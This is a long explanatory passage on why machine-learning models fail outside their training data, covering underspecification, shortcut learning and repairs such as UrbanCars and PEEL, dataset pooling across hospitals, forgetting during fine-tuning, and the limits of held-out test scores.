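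D'Amour and colleagues used the same method to test how much language models relied on stereotypes. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch on the same text, then adapted each one 20 times to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The accuracy of the 100 resulting models ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The team also measured how closely each model's association of occupations with women followed the actual share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, which means some models relied much more on gender than others.

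In another case, the training data had no pictures from one type of camera. The team made ten copies of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on pictures from that type of camera than on the ordinary test set. A statistical test that allowed for the smaller number of pictures from that camera (287, compared with 3,712) still found a difference. A hospital with that camera could get a better or worse model by chance, and the developer's usual test would not show which.

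### When the data fit two accounts

Data from outside the training collection revealed all these differences. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that it is impossible in general to work out from the training data alone which features will remain reliable elsewhere.

They give an example with pictures of the digits 0 and 1, coloured red or green. Each picture has a label, 0 or 1, and each colour stands for one of the labels. The dataset combines two sources of equal size, without recording which picture came from which source. It contains these proportions:

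| Does the shape match the label? | Does the colour match the label? | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

In one causal account, the shape determines the label, with an error in 25% of cases. The colour then depends on the label, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. On this account, a model should use the shape, because the link between colour and label changes between sources.

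Another possible explanation is that the colour determines the label, with an error in 15% of cases. The shape then depends on the label, matching it 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. In this case, a model should use the colour.

On both accounts, the shape matches the label in 75% of the combined data and the colour in 85%. Both match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of pictures on either account, and the other three rows are also the same. A billion more pictures collected in the same way would have the same proportions, so they would not help tell the two accounts apart. Lin and colleagues prove that such a rival account exists for a broad class of datasets.

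They also built both versions of the dataset and trained models on each. In the test pictures, the unreliable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Models trained the ordinary way scored 14.5% when shape was the reliable feature and 80.1% when colour was. A method called EIIL, which is designed to reconstruct the missing sources, scored 67.2% and 17.8% respectively. It did well in the first case because its built-in assumptions happened to suit that dataset.

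A method that was given the source of each picture did well on both, with 66.4% and 84.7%. Models given only the reliable feature scored 72.1% and 85.0%. The source is useful because it shows which relationship changes. If shape matches the label 75% of the time in both sources while colour goes from 80% to 90%, colour is the unreliable feature. Collectors who pool data from several hospitals or websites without recording where each example came from discard information that a model might need. Lin and colleagues suggest that the time or place of collection can sometimes serve the same purpose.

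The proof still allows a method to succeed if its assumptions fit the problem, but something other than the inputs and labels has to justify those assumptions. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) starts from the same limit and considers getting additional information from edits that change a suspected shortcut but not the correct label. Someone who replaces the grass behind a cow with sand knows that the picture still shows a cow, which the original photographs could not have established.

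### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A coverage gap would be less dangerous if a model's confidence were always low for inputs that fall in it, because a person could then take over. Classifiers calculate confidence from a score for each category. The further one score is ahead of the others, the higher the confidence.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence can be very misleading on such inputs. For example, if a network gives two categories scores of 2 and 1, its confidence in the first is 73%. As every number in the input is multiplied by the same growing factor, the input moves further from the training data. Far enough out, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between them keeps growing. When the gap reaches 10, the confidence is above 99.99%.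 Under a very mild condition, this happens in almost every direction. A system that refuses to answer only when its confidence is low would therefore still answer on these inputs.

Real inputs may never go that far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Also, not every network uses ReLU units. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested a smoother replacement called GELU. In the experiment, the network's output kept rising or falling on both sides of its training data, although the behaviour of a single GELU unit suggests that it should flatten out on one side.

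There is also good evidence that networks' predictions often become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained models on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier with ten equally common categories, this means about 10% confidence in each.

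Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the strength of the signals inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends more on fixed numbers that the network adds regardless of the input. After training, those numbers produce something close to the best constant answer. The team also used this drift to make models that decline to answer, training them to predict rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so that unfamiliar inputs could lead the model to abstain.

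The two results are compatible, because Hein and colleagues consider more extreme inputs than the shifted photographs in the other experiments. But the drift is only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

The constant answer isn't always cautious, either. If 99% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the best answer without seeing the scan is "99% healthy", so a model that drifted towards it would call an unfamiliar scan healthy with high confidence. Shortcuts can also cause false confidence, since a model that relies on grass can be confident about an empty meadow. The only language model in these experiments was small, so the results are weak evidence about whether today's large ones become less confident when a question is unfamiliar.

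### Combinations that training left out

The examples so far have mostly shown models failing on cases missing from their training data, but researchers at MIT, Harvard and Fujitsu found conditions in which models do much better. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network that has seen one car only from the front and another only from the side can recognise the first car from the side.

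One of their datasets consisted of realistic computer-generated street scenes showing five car models from five ranges of angle, for 25 combinations in total. The team set aside five combinations for testing, chosen so that each car and each angle range appeared in exactly one of them. They trained networks on different numbers of the remaining combinations, always including every car and every angle range. The total number of training images stayed the same, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each. The networks had to identify both the car and the angle range.

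Networks that had seen more combinations did substantially better on unseen ones. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits of different sizes and positions. To check whether the extra combinations had helped only by including angles closer to the missing ones, the researchers repeated the experiment, adding the closest angles first and more distant ones later, and accuracy still rose.

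More varied training data improved accuracy on unfamiliar combinations but somewhat reduced it on familiar ones. Xavier Boix, the study's senior author, told Zewe (2022), in *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, that "there is a tension here". A developer who looked only at a held-out test set of familiar combinations would have preferred the less varied training data, even though it made the model less accurate on other combinations.

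The networks' internal units suggest how they managed the new combinations. With more varied data, more of the units specialised. Some responded to a particular car from any angle, and others to a particular angle whatever the car. A unit that responds to a Ford Thunderbird from any angle can respond even when the network has never seen the car from that angle. This explanation rests on a positive correlation between specialisation and accuracy. Training separate networks to identify the car and the angle increased both specialisation and accuracy, by so much that the team at first suspected a bug.

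This result weakens the argument that failures concentrate where the data has gaps. The loss included no errors on the missing combinations, yet training on other combinations improved the network's answers on them. The result also suggests that a missing combination is less serious than a missing element, such as a car or an angle that appears nowhere in the data, because the network has learned the parts of a missing combination separately. A network that has never seen a Thunderbird has not learned that part and cannot give "Thunderbird" as an answer.

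The difference is one of degree, though. Madan and colleagues also tested whether their networks could name the cars from completely new angles and judge the angle of four completely new cars. More varied training data helped with both. Missing combinations can also still cause failures. Networks failed to recognize cows at the beach, even though cows and beaches are both common in photographs. In those networks' training data, cows nearly always appeared with grass. The most successful networks in the Madan study had seen each car from several angles, so the angle was a poor guide to the car.

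This makes Saenko's calculation less discouraging for dataset collectors. Ten factors with five settings each make nearly ten million combinations but only fifty settings. If networks could reliably handle new combinations of familiar settings, a dataset would need to include all fifty in a good variety of combinations, which is a realistic aim. The MIT experiments tested combinations of only two factors, so they don't show how much variety ten factors would require.

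## How repairing one gap can open another

When a dataset turns out to lack something, researchers often build another that contains it. Torralba and Efros describe the history of image datasets as a chain of such reactions. In 1972, researchers scanned a magazine photograph of a woman, now known as Lena, as a change from dull laboratory test pictures. The later COIL-100 dataset showed a hundred household objects, all on a black background. Collections of professional photographs then added complex backgrounds. Caltech-101 and LabelMe were also reactions to their predecessors. Researchers then built ImageNet and other very large collections because the earlier ones were too small to capture the variety of the real world.

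Torralba and Efros accept that this may be progress, but they also see "a bit of a vicious cycle" in it, because the new datasets had much the same biases in a different form. Their own measurements look more encouraging, since models trained on later datasets did less badly on other datasets. When they tested each of their six car detectors on the datasets it had not been trained on, the detector trained on Caltech-101, the earliest of the six, had an average precision of 22.2, compared with 49.9 for ImageNet and 51.9 for SUN09, two of the latest. Person detectors showed a similar pattern.

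These collections differ in many ways at once, so their history can't show whether fixing one fault causes another. To find out, researchers have to apply a *repair*, a change to the data or training that targets one known failure, and then measure what happens to other failures.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars for this purpose in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). They made each picture by pasting a car onto the centre of a background and another object to its right, using images from existing collections. The model has to decide whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. The backgrounds and objects are also either urban, such as alleys and stop signs, or country, such as forest roads and cows.

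The background and the object are both shortcuts. In the training pictures, each matches the type of car 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of the pictures (0.95 × 0.95) and neither matches in 0.25%. Only the background is unusual in 4.75%, and only the object is unusual in another 4.75%. The test pictures contain all combinations equally often.

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way had 97.6% accuracy with groups weighted by their share of the training data. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual for the car, 11.2 points lower when only the nearby object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. With both unusual, the model was right about 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the surroundings influenced its answers more than the car did.

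Li and colleagues tried fourteen existing repair methods on UrbanCars. Some alter the training pictures in general ways, and one edits the suspected shortcuts. Four use labels for the background and object in each picture, and another four are designed to infer such labels from how a model learns.

The methods that use labels gave the clearest results, because the team could supply labels for one shortcut and withhold them for the other. The table shows two of these methods, Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst, and SUBG, which discards pictures until all groups are the same size. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same model's accuracy on pictures in the training proportions.

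| Method | Labels supplied | Background unusual | Object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| SUBG | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

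With all four methods of this kind, labels for one shortcut reduced the loss from that shortcut but multiplied the loss from the other by between 1.2 and 3.9, making the model worse where it had been fairly good. All four methods also reduced the loss on pictures where both shortcuts were unusual, which was where the model had been worst.

Using labels for both shortcuts reduced all three losses, but sometimes greatly lowered accuracy on pictures mixed in the same proportions as the training set. SUBG's accuracy on those pictures fell to 71.1%, probably because making the groups equal in size leaves only about 1% of the training pictures.

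Methods that infer the labels can repair either shortcut, depending on a detail of their set-up. EIIL, which failed on one of the two coloured-digit datasets, starts from an ordinary model that has had little training. When that model was trained for one pass through the data, EIIL cut the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 24.7. After two passes, the effect reversed: the background loss was 21.5 points and the object loss was 6.8.

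Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which an ordinary model learns the two shortcuts. After one pass, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The early model therefore gives EIIL good information about the background, while the later one provides more about the object.

General-purpose methods can have the same side effect. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, cut the object loss to 4.8 points but nearly tripled the background loss, to 45.0. But three of the ten methods that use no labels made neither loss worse, and a few of the increases among the others were below one point, small enough to be chance.

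### A watermark on cardboard boxes

UrbanCars is artificial, and its makers chose the strength of both shortcuts. Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet's "carton" category. Many of its training pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or someone who works there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set, has one. A ResNet-50 recognised 48% of those cartons, compared with an average of 76% for all categories.

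To measure how much models use the watermark, the team put a similar one on every picture in the validation set and named the result ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark made it label other things, such as a goldfish, as cartons. Every model the team tested lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average.

The team then applied repairs to ImageNet and measured three shortcuts: watermark, texture and background. Each existing method increased the measured reliance on at least one of them, but mostly by very little. For example, training on pictures with altered textures raised the background loss from 5.2 to 5.7 points. It also raised the watermark's boost to carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 pictures per category, so six points is three pictures. ImageNet therefore gives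 much weaker evidence of this side effect than UrbanCars does.

Li and colleagues also designed their own repair, called Last Layer Ensemble. It requires a list of known shortcuts and a way to edit each one in a picture. The network uses the same earlier layers for every picture but has a separate final layer for each kind of edit and one for unedited pictures. An additional small classifier estimates what kind of change a new picture shows and weights the final layers' answers accordingly.

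On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points while keeping 96.7% accuracy on data with the training proportions. On ImageNet, it cut the watermark loss from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the background loss from 5.2 to 3.8, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. However, one of the two texture losses fell only from 69.4 to 61.0 points. A repair can therefore avoid the trade-off when developers know all the shortcuts, but they could not have listed the carton watermark before someone noticed it.

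### Which groups lose

Alavi derives a rule that predicts when a repair will harm a group. The rule concerns a simplified model that combines one true feature, such as the shape of the car, with several shortcuts. Each shortcut is either helpful, pointing to the right answer, or misleading, pointing to the wrong one. Inputs with the same pattern of helpful and misleading shortcuts form a group, and each group has a margin:

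margin = strength of the true feature + strengths of the unrepaired helpful shortcuts − strengths of the unrepaired misleading shortcuts

The model is right when the margin is above zero. A repaired shortcut no longer affects the decision, so it drops out of the sum.

In the standard version of the model, a feature that agrees with the label with probability p has a strength of log(p / (1 − p)). A background that matches the car 95% of the time has a strength of log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. The rule adds these strengths together, which is how evidence from independent clues is combined in elementary probability theory.

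Suppose the true feature has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the nearby object 2.5. The table shows each group's margin under each choice of repairs.

| Background | Object | No repair | Object repaired | Background repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 7.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 1.5 | −1 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 2.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 2 |
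| Misleading | Misleading | −3.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |

Without repairs, the model fails one group out of four, with a margin of 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5. After a repair that removes only the object's influence, it fails two groups, each with a margin of 2 − 3 = −1. The model now gets the group with a misleading background and a helpful object wrong, because the object no longer helps offset the background. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support.

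The lowest margin has nevertheless improved, from −3.5 to −1. The model is still wrong at −1, so a developer who tested all four groups would see only the new failure. Repairing both shortcuts gives every group a margin of 2, so the model is right for all four.

Under the rule, a model can get worse on unusual backgrounds without relying on the background more than before. In the worked example, the background has a strength of 3 both before and after the repair of the object shortcut. This may also explain the UrbanCars results, which Li and colleagues interpret as showing that repairing one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other.

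Real networks may also change how much they use a shortcut. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models did worst when the background was the only shortcut in the training pictures, and better when the only shortcut was a watermark. Models trained on pictures with both fell in between, apparently because they relied less on the background. The researchers conclude that removing a weak shortcut may push a model towards a stronger one. They inferred this by comparing separately trained models, which is a less direct test than making a repair.

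Alavi's rule also implies that repairs can stop once the true feature is stronger than all the unrepaired shortcuts combined, because the model then gets every group right. If the true feature in the example had a strength of 2.8, repairing the background alone would be enough, because the object's strength is only 2.5. It is most efficient to repair the strongest shortcut first.

### Testing the rule

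The proofs assume a linear model, shortcuts that vary independently for a given label, and edits to every training input. When Alavi fitted linear models to simulated data that met these conditions, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred. When half of the training inputs were edited, only 35% did, because the repaired shortcuts kept some of their influence and still supported the right answer. Many practical repairs mix edited and original examples, so they may do less harm than the rule predicts, but they also remove less of the shortcut.

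The work is a preprint, and according to its disclosure statement, AI tools helped formulate the claims, draft the proofs, and design and run the experiments. Other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the exact figures.

Alavi also tested the rule on deep networks. In one experiment, a network had to tell cats from dogs in pictures that also contained four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on pictures like the training data, but 0% *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

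Alavi then trained networks with every combination of repairs. The rule correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy. When a repair removed a helpful shortcut while another shortcut was still misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. With all four shortcuts repaired, worst-group accuracy reached 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% possible from the animal's appearance alone in this set-up.

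One of the rule's predictions failed, that a repair would not affect groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been repaired already. These groups lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the loss to cases where the animal is hard to recognise and the network had relied on the helpful shortcuts.

In a version with eight shortcuts, Alavi repaired four and tested the network on groups in which only the other four could mislead it. Accuracy on these groups fell by 42.4 points. Eleven of the fifteen groups got significantly worse and none got better. The network did not learn from the four repairs to concentrate on the animal in general.

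The losses were much smaller with photographs of real birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. This network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it could already recognise the birds well. Repairing the background gap lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Repairing the watermark gap lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repair, 85.8% with the watermark repair and 98.2% with both. A developer would probably accept these trade-offs unless the group that lost accuracy mattered more than the others.

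Faulty edits can do more damage than incomplete ones. Alavi deliberately replaced the bird in 5% of the edited pictures with one from the other category but left the label unchanged. Worst-group accuracy with the background repair then fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the 66.5% the network achieved with no repair.

Alavi turned the theory into a repair procedure called PEEL. It applies possible edits, measures how much each one moves the model's output, has a sample of the edits checked for damage, and retrains the model. The table compares worst-group accuracy on three datasets. *Waterbirds* is a standard test like the bird experiment but without watermarks. The third column gives the best result among three methods that need each picture labeled by group.

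| Dataset | No repair | Best with group labels | PEEL, exact edits | PEEL, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 89.6% | 98.2% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

Exact edits are possible here because the datasets' makers assembled the pictures from separate parts. For ordinary photographs, an image generator has to make the edits, and it often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic check changed the type of background. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which gender is a shortcut for blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with generated edits and 44.8% without any repair. Current tools therefore can't yet repair datasets of real photographs as well as is possible in theory.

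### Adding a second hospital

Developers often respond to a gap by adding data from another source, which can help a great deal but can also create a shortcut that neither source contained. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this with four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital. They trained one model to detect a disease using X-rays from one hospital, and another using X-rays from that hospital and a second one. They then tested both models on the same set of X-rays from both hospitals.

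The team divided the test X-rays into four groups, the ill and the healthy patients at each hospital, and recorded the model's accuracy on its worst group. Training on both hospitals instead of one lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because the added data came from a hospital that was part of the test. When the team kept the total number of training images the same, accuracy on the worst group fell in 51% of comparisons.

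Compton and colleagues trace the harm to differences in how common a disease is in each dataset. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection, MIMIC, but only 1.3% of those in another, NIH. A model trained on the combined data can improve its average score by using an X-ray's source to predict pneumonia, although knowing the source doesn't help to tell ill patients from healthy ones at the same hospital. The model then tends to miss pneumonia at NIH and predict it too often at MIMIC.

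To use the hospital as a shortcut, a model must recognise it from the X-ray, which proved easy. A network given only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray identified the correct hospital out of four 73% of the time. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, the model also improved on patients whom the hospital shortcut would classify correctly and got worse on the rest, as one would expect if it used the shortcut.

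Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital with few ill patients makes the disease rarer in the training data as a whole. A model may then diagnose the disease less often everywhere and miss more ill patients, even if it ignores which hospital each patient came from. The harm tended to be greatest when the disease was rarer in the added hospital's data, which fits both explanations.

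One remedy is to remove healthy patients from the data of the hospital where the disease is rarer until the disease is equally common in both datasets. This *balancing* improved the two-hospital model in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those improved models did better than a model trained on one hospital. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had already helped, balancing made the model worse in 26, probably because it discards data.

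The models were weak to begin with, which limits what hospitals can conclude from the exact percentages. Median worst-group accuracy was 16% for pneumonia and 36% for an enlarged heart. Adding the second hospital's data nearly always helped with the enlarged heart, and Compton and colleagues suggest that models rely less on the hospital as a clue when a disease is easy to see. They also mention an earlier study in which adding a hospital improved average accuracy. The two findings are compatible because average accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group falls.

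### What fine-tuning can cost

A newer version of the problem occurs when developers *fine-tune* a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at law or programming. The new loss usually measures error only on those examples, so the training can damage abilities that they don't exercise. Researchers call a severe case *catastrophic forgetting*.

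*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned language models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular public models, eight specialised in mathematics and eight in programming. The researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional value of meals. The mathematics models' average score on a hard competition rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, but their average on a test of following instructions fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. Across all the measures of general ability, the average loss was 33.2 points.

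The nutrition models account for much of that average. They had learned from meal descriptions in English, and one of them gave a carbohydrate value for the message "Hello, world!". The share of non-food messages that they recognised as such fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. Without the two nutrition measures, the average loss is about 24 points. Many of the tests also check the form of an answer, such as whether a program has exactly three comment lines. The models may therefore have kept more of their knowledge than the scores suggest, although a user who needs a particular format still doesn't get it.

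Tang and colleagues undid most of the damage without further training. They gave the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model as a suggestion and let the original model write the final reply. This recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance and kept 92.0% of the gains.

Losses from fine-tuning are often uneven. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025), a small model's score on school mathematics fell from 33.5% to 3.7%, while its score on a common-sense test hardly changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one collection of reasoning problems lowered its score in all fourteen subjects of a broad knowledge test, by 12% in engineering but only 0.1% in business.

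In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal and medical material and measured many kinds of behaviour before and afterwards, looking for losses that the usual tests miss. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter model scored 0.4% higher on a standard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Training on general material produced similar losses overall, so the specialised subject matter wasn't the main cause.

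The training method mattered more. In a comparison under matched conditions, training on example answers led to an average loss of 12.7%, while training a model to prefer the better of two answers led to a loss of less than 3%. Some users may welcome some of the changes that Thede and colleagues count as losses, such as shorter answers.

Other cases show little or no loss. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write programs in FORM, a language for algebra. The researchers trained only 0.5% as many parameters as the full model has, and its scores on three general tests fell by 2.6, 1.5 and 0.6 points. Thede and colleagues found that similar restrictions on training reduce forgetting but usually reduce learning too. Three tests are also too few to rule out a loss like the one across languages.

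In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the strongest evidence that forgetting is avoidable. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the number of examples used for each adjustment. In one experiment, where a model learned to choose software tools and fill in their settings, a gentler configuration scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than an aggressive one but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. In another, a gentle configuration outperformed an earlier team's fine-tuned model on the new task and left earlier abilities essentially intact.

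A lower learning rate doesn't always help, however. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems at two learning rates. At the higher rate, the model's score on a broad knowledge test rose from 61.8% to 69.3%, but its score on following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At the lower rate, the same amount of training left both scores worse, at 58.6% and 40.5%. A second pass through the data raised the knowledge score to 69.4%, but the instruction score only reached 41.6%. The same training can therefore improve a model in subjects it didn't target while damaging another ability.

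Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing the configuration with the best combined score on the new task and earlier abilities. In the software-tools experiment, a developer who looked only at the new task would have picked the aggressive configuration, for a gain of about one point. But this method can protect only the abilities that developers choose to test. Joshi and colleagues tested nine categories, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. None of them covers performance across languages, where the 80-billion-parameter legal model had its large loss.

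## Why rising test scores can hide the gaps

Developers can protect only the abilities they test, and whatever kept an input out of the training data usually kept it out of the held-out test set too. Every example in both sets has s = 1, meaning it was selected, so the test score estimates accuracy only on selected examples.

Suppose that 10% of the inputs a model meets in use are of a kind absent from the collection, and that the model errs on 2% of the rest. The held-out test reports an error rate of 2%. If e is the error rate on the missing kind, the true error rate is:

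true error = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × e = 1.8% + 0.1 × e

The model's true error rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if it gets all the missing inputs right, to 11.8%, if it gets them all wrong. The higher figure is almost six times the error rate measured on the test, and the test can't show where in this range the model falls.

A larger test set with the same gap doesn't narrow the range from 1.8% to 11.8%, because that range comes from the missing inputs, not from chance. With 10,000 test examples, the measured 2% is probably within 0.3 points of the model's real error rate on the covered inputs, and a million examples would only reduce that margin to about 0.03 points. A small random sample from actual use would be much more informative, provided somebody can label it correctly. Among 200 such inputs, about 20 would be of the missing kind. A model that errs on 60% of those would make about 16 mistakes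 in the whole sample, compared with the 4 expected from a 2% error rate.

The held-out test can also rank the worse model higher. Suppose 10% of real-world inputs are of kinds missing from the dataset. Model A errs on 2% of covered inputs and 60% of missing ones, while model B errs on 3% and 10%. Model A scores better on the held-out test, which contains only covered inputs, but its error rate across all inputs is 7.8%, more than twice model B's 3.7%.

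A developer who knew that the missing kind made up 10% of use could at least calculate the range. Usually nobody knows that figure either, so the worst case is unknown.

### Testing on somebody else's pictures

We can learn something about e by testing a model on a collection that other people put together. Torralba and Efros complained in 2011 that hardly any papers did this, so they ran one such test themselves. They took six image collections with labelled cars and people, and trained a separate classifier on each. They trained each car classifier on 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, then tested how well it could pick out 50 pictures with cars from among 1,000 without. They scored the results by average precision, on which a random ordering would get about 5.

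The car classifiers averaged 53.4 on test pictures from their own collections and 27.5 on those from the other five. Differences in difficulty between the test sets can't explain this drop, because each test set counts equally in both averages. Caltech-101 accounts for a good part of it, since its classifier scored 96.9 on its own collection and 26.7 on the others. But even among the four collections that remain after excluding Caltech-101 and MSRC, which Torralba and Efros considered too easy, the average falls from 38.7 to 22.6.

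Classifiers' scores on their own datasets were also a poor guide to which would do best on other datasets. The classifier trained on PASCAL VOC scored only 35.2 on its own dataset, compared with 96.9 for the one trained on Caltech-101, but it averaged 32.6 on the other datasets, which was higher than the Caltech-101 classifier's average.

Two easy collections, Caltech-101 and MSRC, make some person classifiers appear to do better on other datasets than on their own. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere, but that average includes 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC. It scored no more than 11.8 on any of the other three. The classifier trained on PASCAL VOC scored 20.7 on PASCAL VOC and averaged 27.1 elsewhere, and that average is misleading for the same reason.

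A fairer comparison keeps the test set the same and changes the training data. On each of the five other test sets, the ImageNet classifier was worse at finding people than the classifier trained on that test set's own collection. It scored 76.7 on Caltech-101, for instance, against 99.6 for the classifier trained on Caltech-101, and 11.1 on LabelMe, against 26.6 for the one trained on LabelMe. The PASCAL VOC classifier also scored lower in all five of its comparisons. A model can therefore score higher on an unfamiliar test set than on its own and still be held back by mismatched training data.

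Torralba and Efros also calculated how many training examples from one collection give the same score as a single example from another. For finding cars in PASCAL VOC, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC car. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL VOC cars would take about 50,000 LabelMe cars. An example was always worth less outside its own collection, and Caltech-101 cars were worth nothing on PASCAL VOC.

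These classifiers are long obsolete, so the size of the drops says little about present-day models.

### Why researchers share so few tests

If researchers working on a problem used many different datasets, they would have a better chance of noticing what any one of them lacks. Koch and three co-authors examined how concentrated that use is in the original 2021 study of benchmarks. (The figure of 43,140 given earlier from Koch's summary counts uses of datasets, which came from 26,535 papers.)

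Their data came from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which papers used which datasets and for which tasks. The analysis of concentration covered 133 tasks, 2,063 datasets and 26,691 papers. For each task, the team calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they use only one. With a correction for small numbers, the formula is:

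Gini = average difference in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

For example, suppose researchers working on a task use five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times. The average dataset is used 20 times, and the average difference between two datasets is 24 uses, so the Gini coefficient is 24 / (2 × 20) = 0.60.

The median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker for language tasks, where its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

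Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though many existed for their own. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets were made specifically for that task, but 57.8% of papers used borrowed ones. Borrowing was much more common in computer vision (71.9%) than in language processing (27.4%). In image generation, only 7.49% of papers evaluated models on a dataset made for that purpose. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

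Koch and colleagues explain this partly by incentives. A good result on a famous benchmark makes a paper more credible, even when a less famous dataset would suit the problem better. Large datasets are also expensive to make, and some need medical records or driving logs that few institutions hold. They accept that some concentration is healthy, because researchers need a common test to compare their methods.

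When research concentrates on a few datasets, a whole field is more likely to share the same coverage gaps, but the study didn't examine what the popular datasets lacked. Its data also end in 2021, so they can't show how concentrated research is now.

### Building ImageNet's test again

Another worry is that researchers who try many versions of a model on the same test and keep whichever scores best may gradually tune their models to that test's pictures. Torralba and Efros called this "creeping overfitting". If it were severe, scores could rise for a decade without models getting better at recognizing even new pictures from the same source.

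Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures in ten categories. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check them. The new sets contained 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

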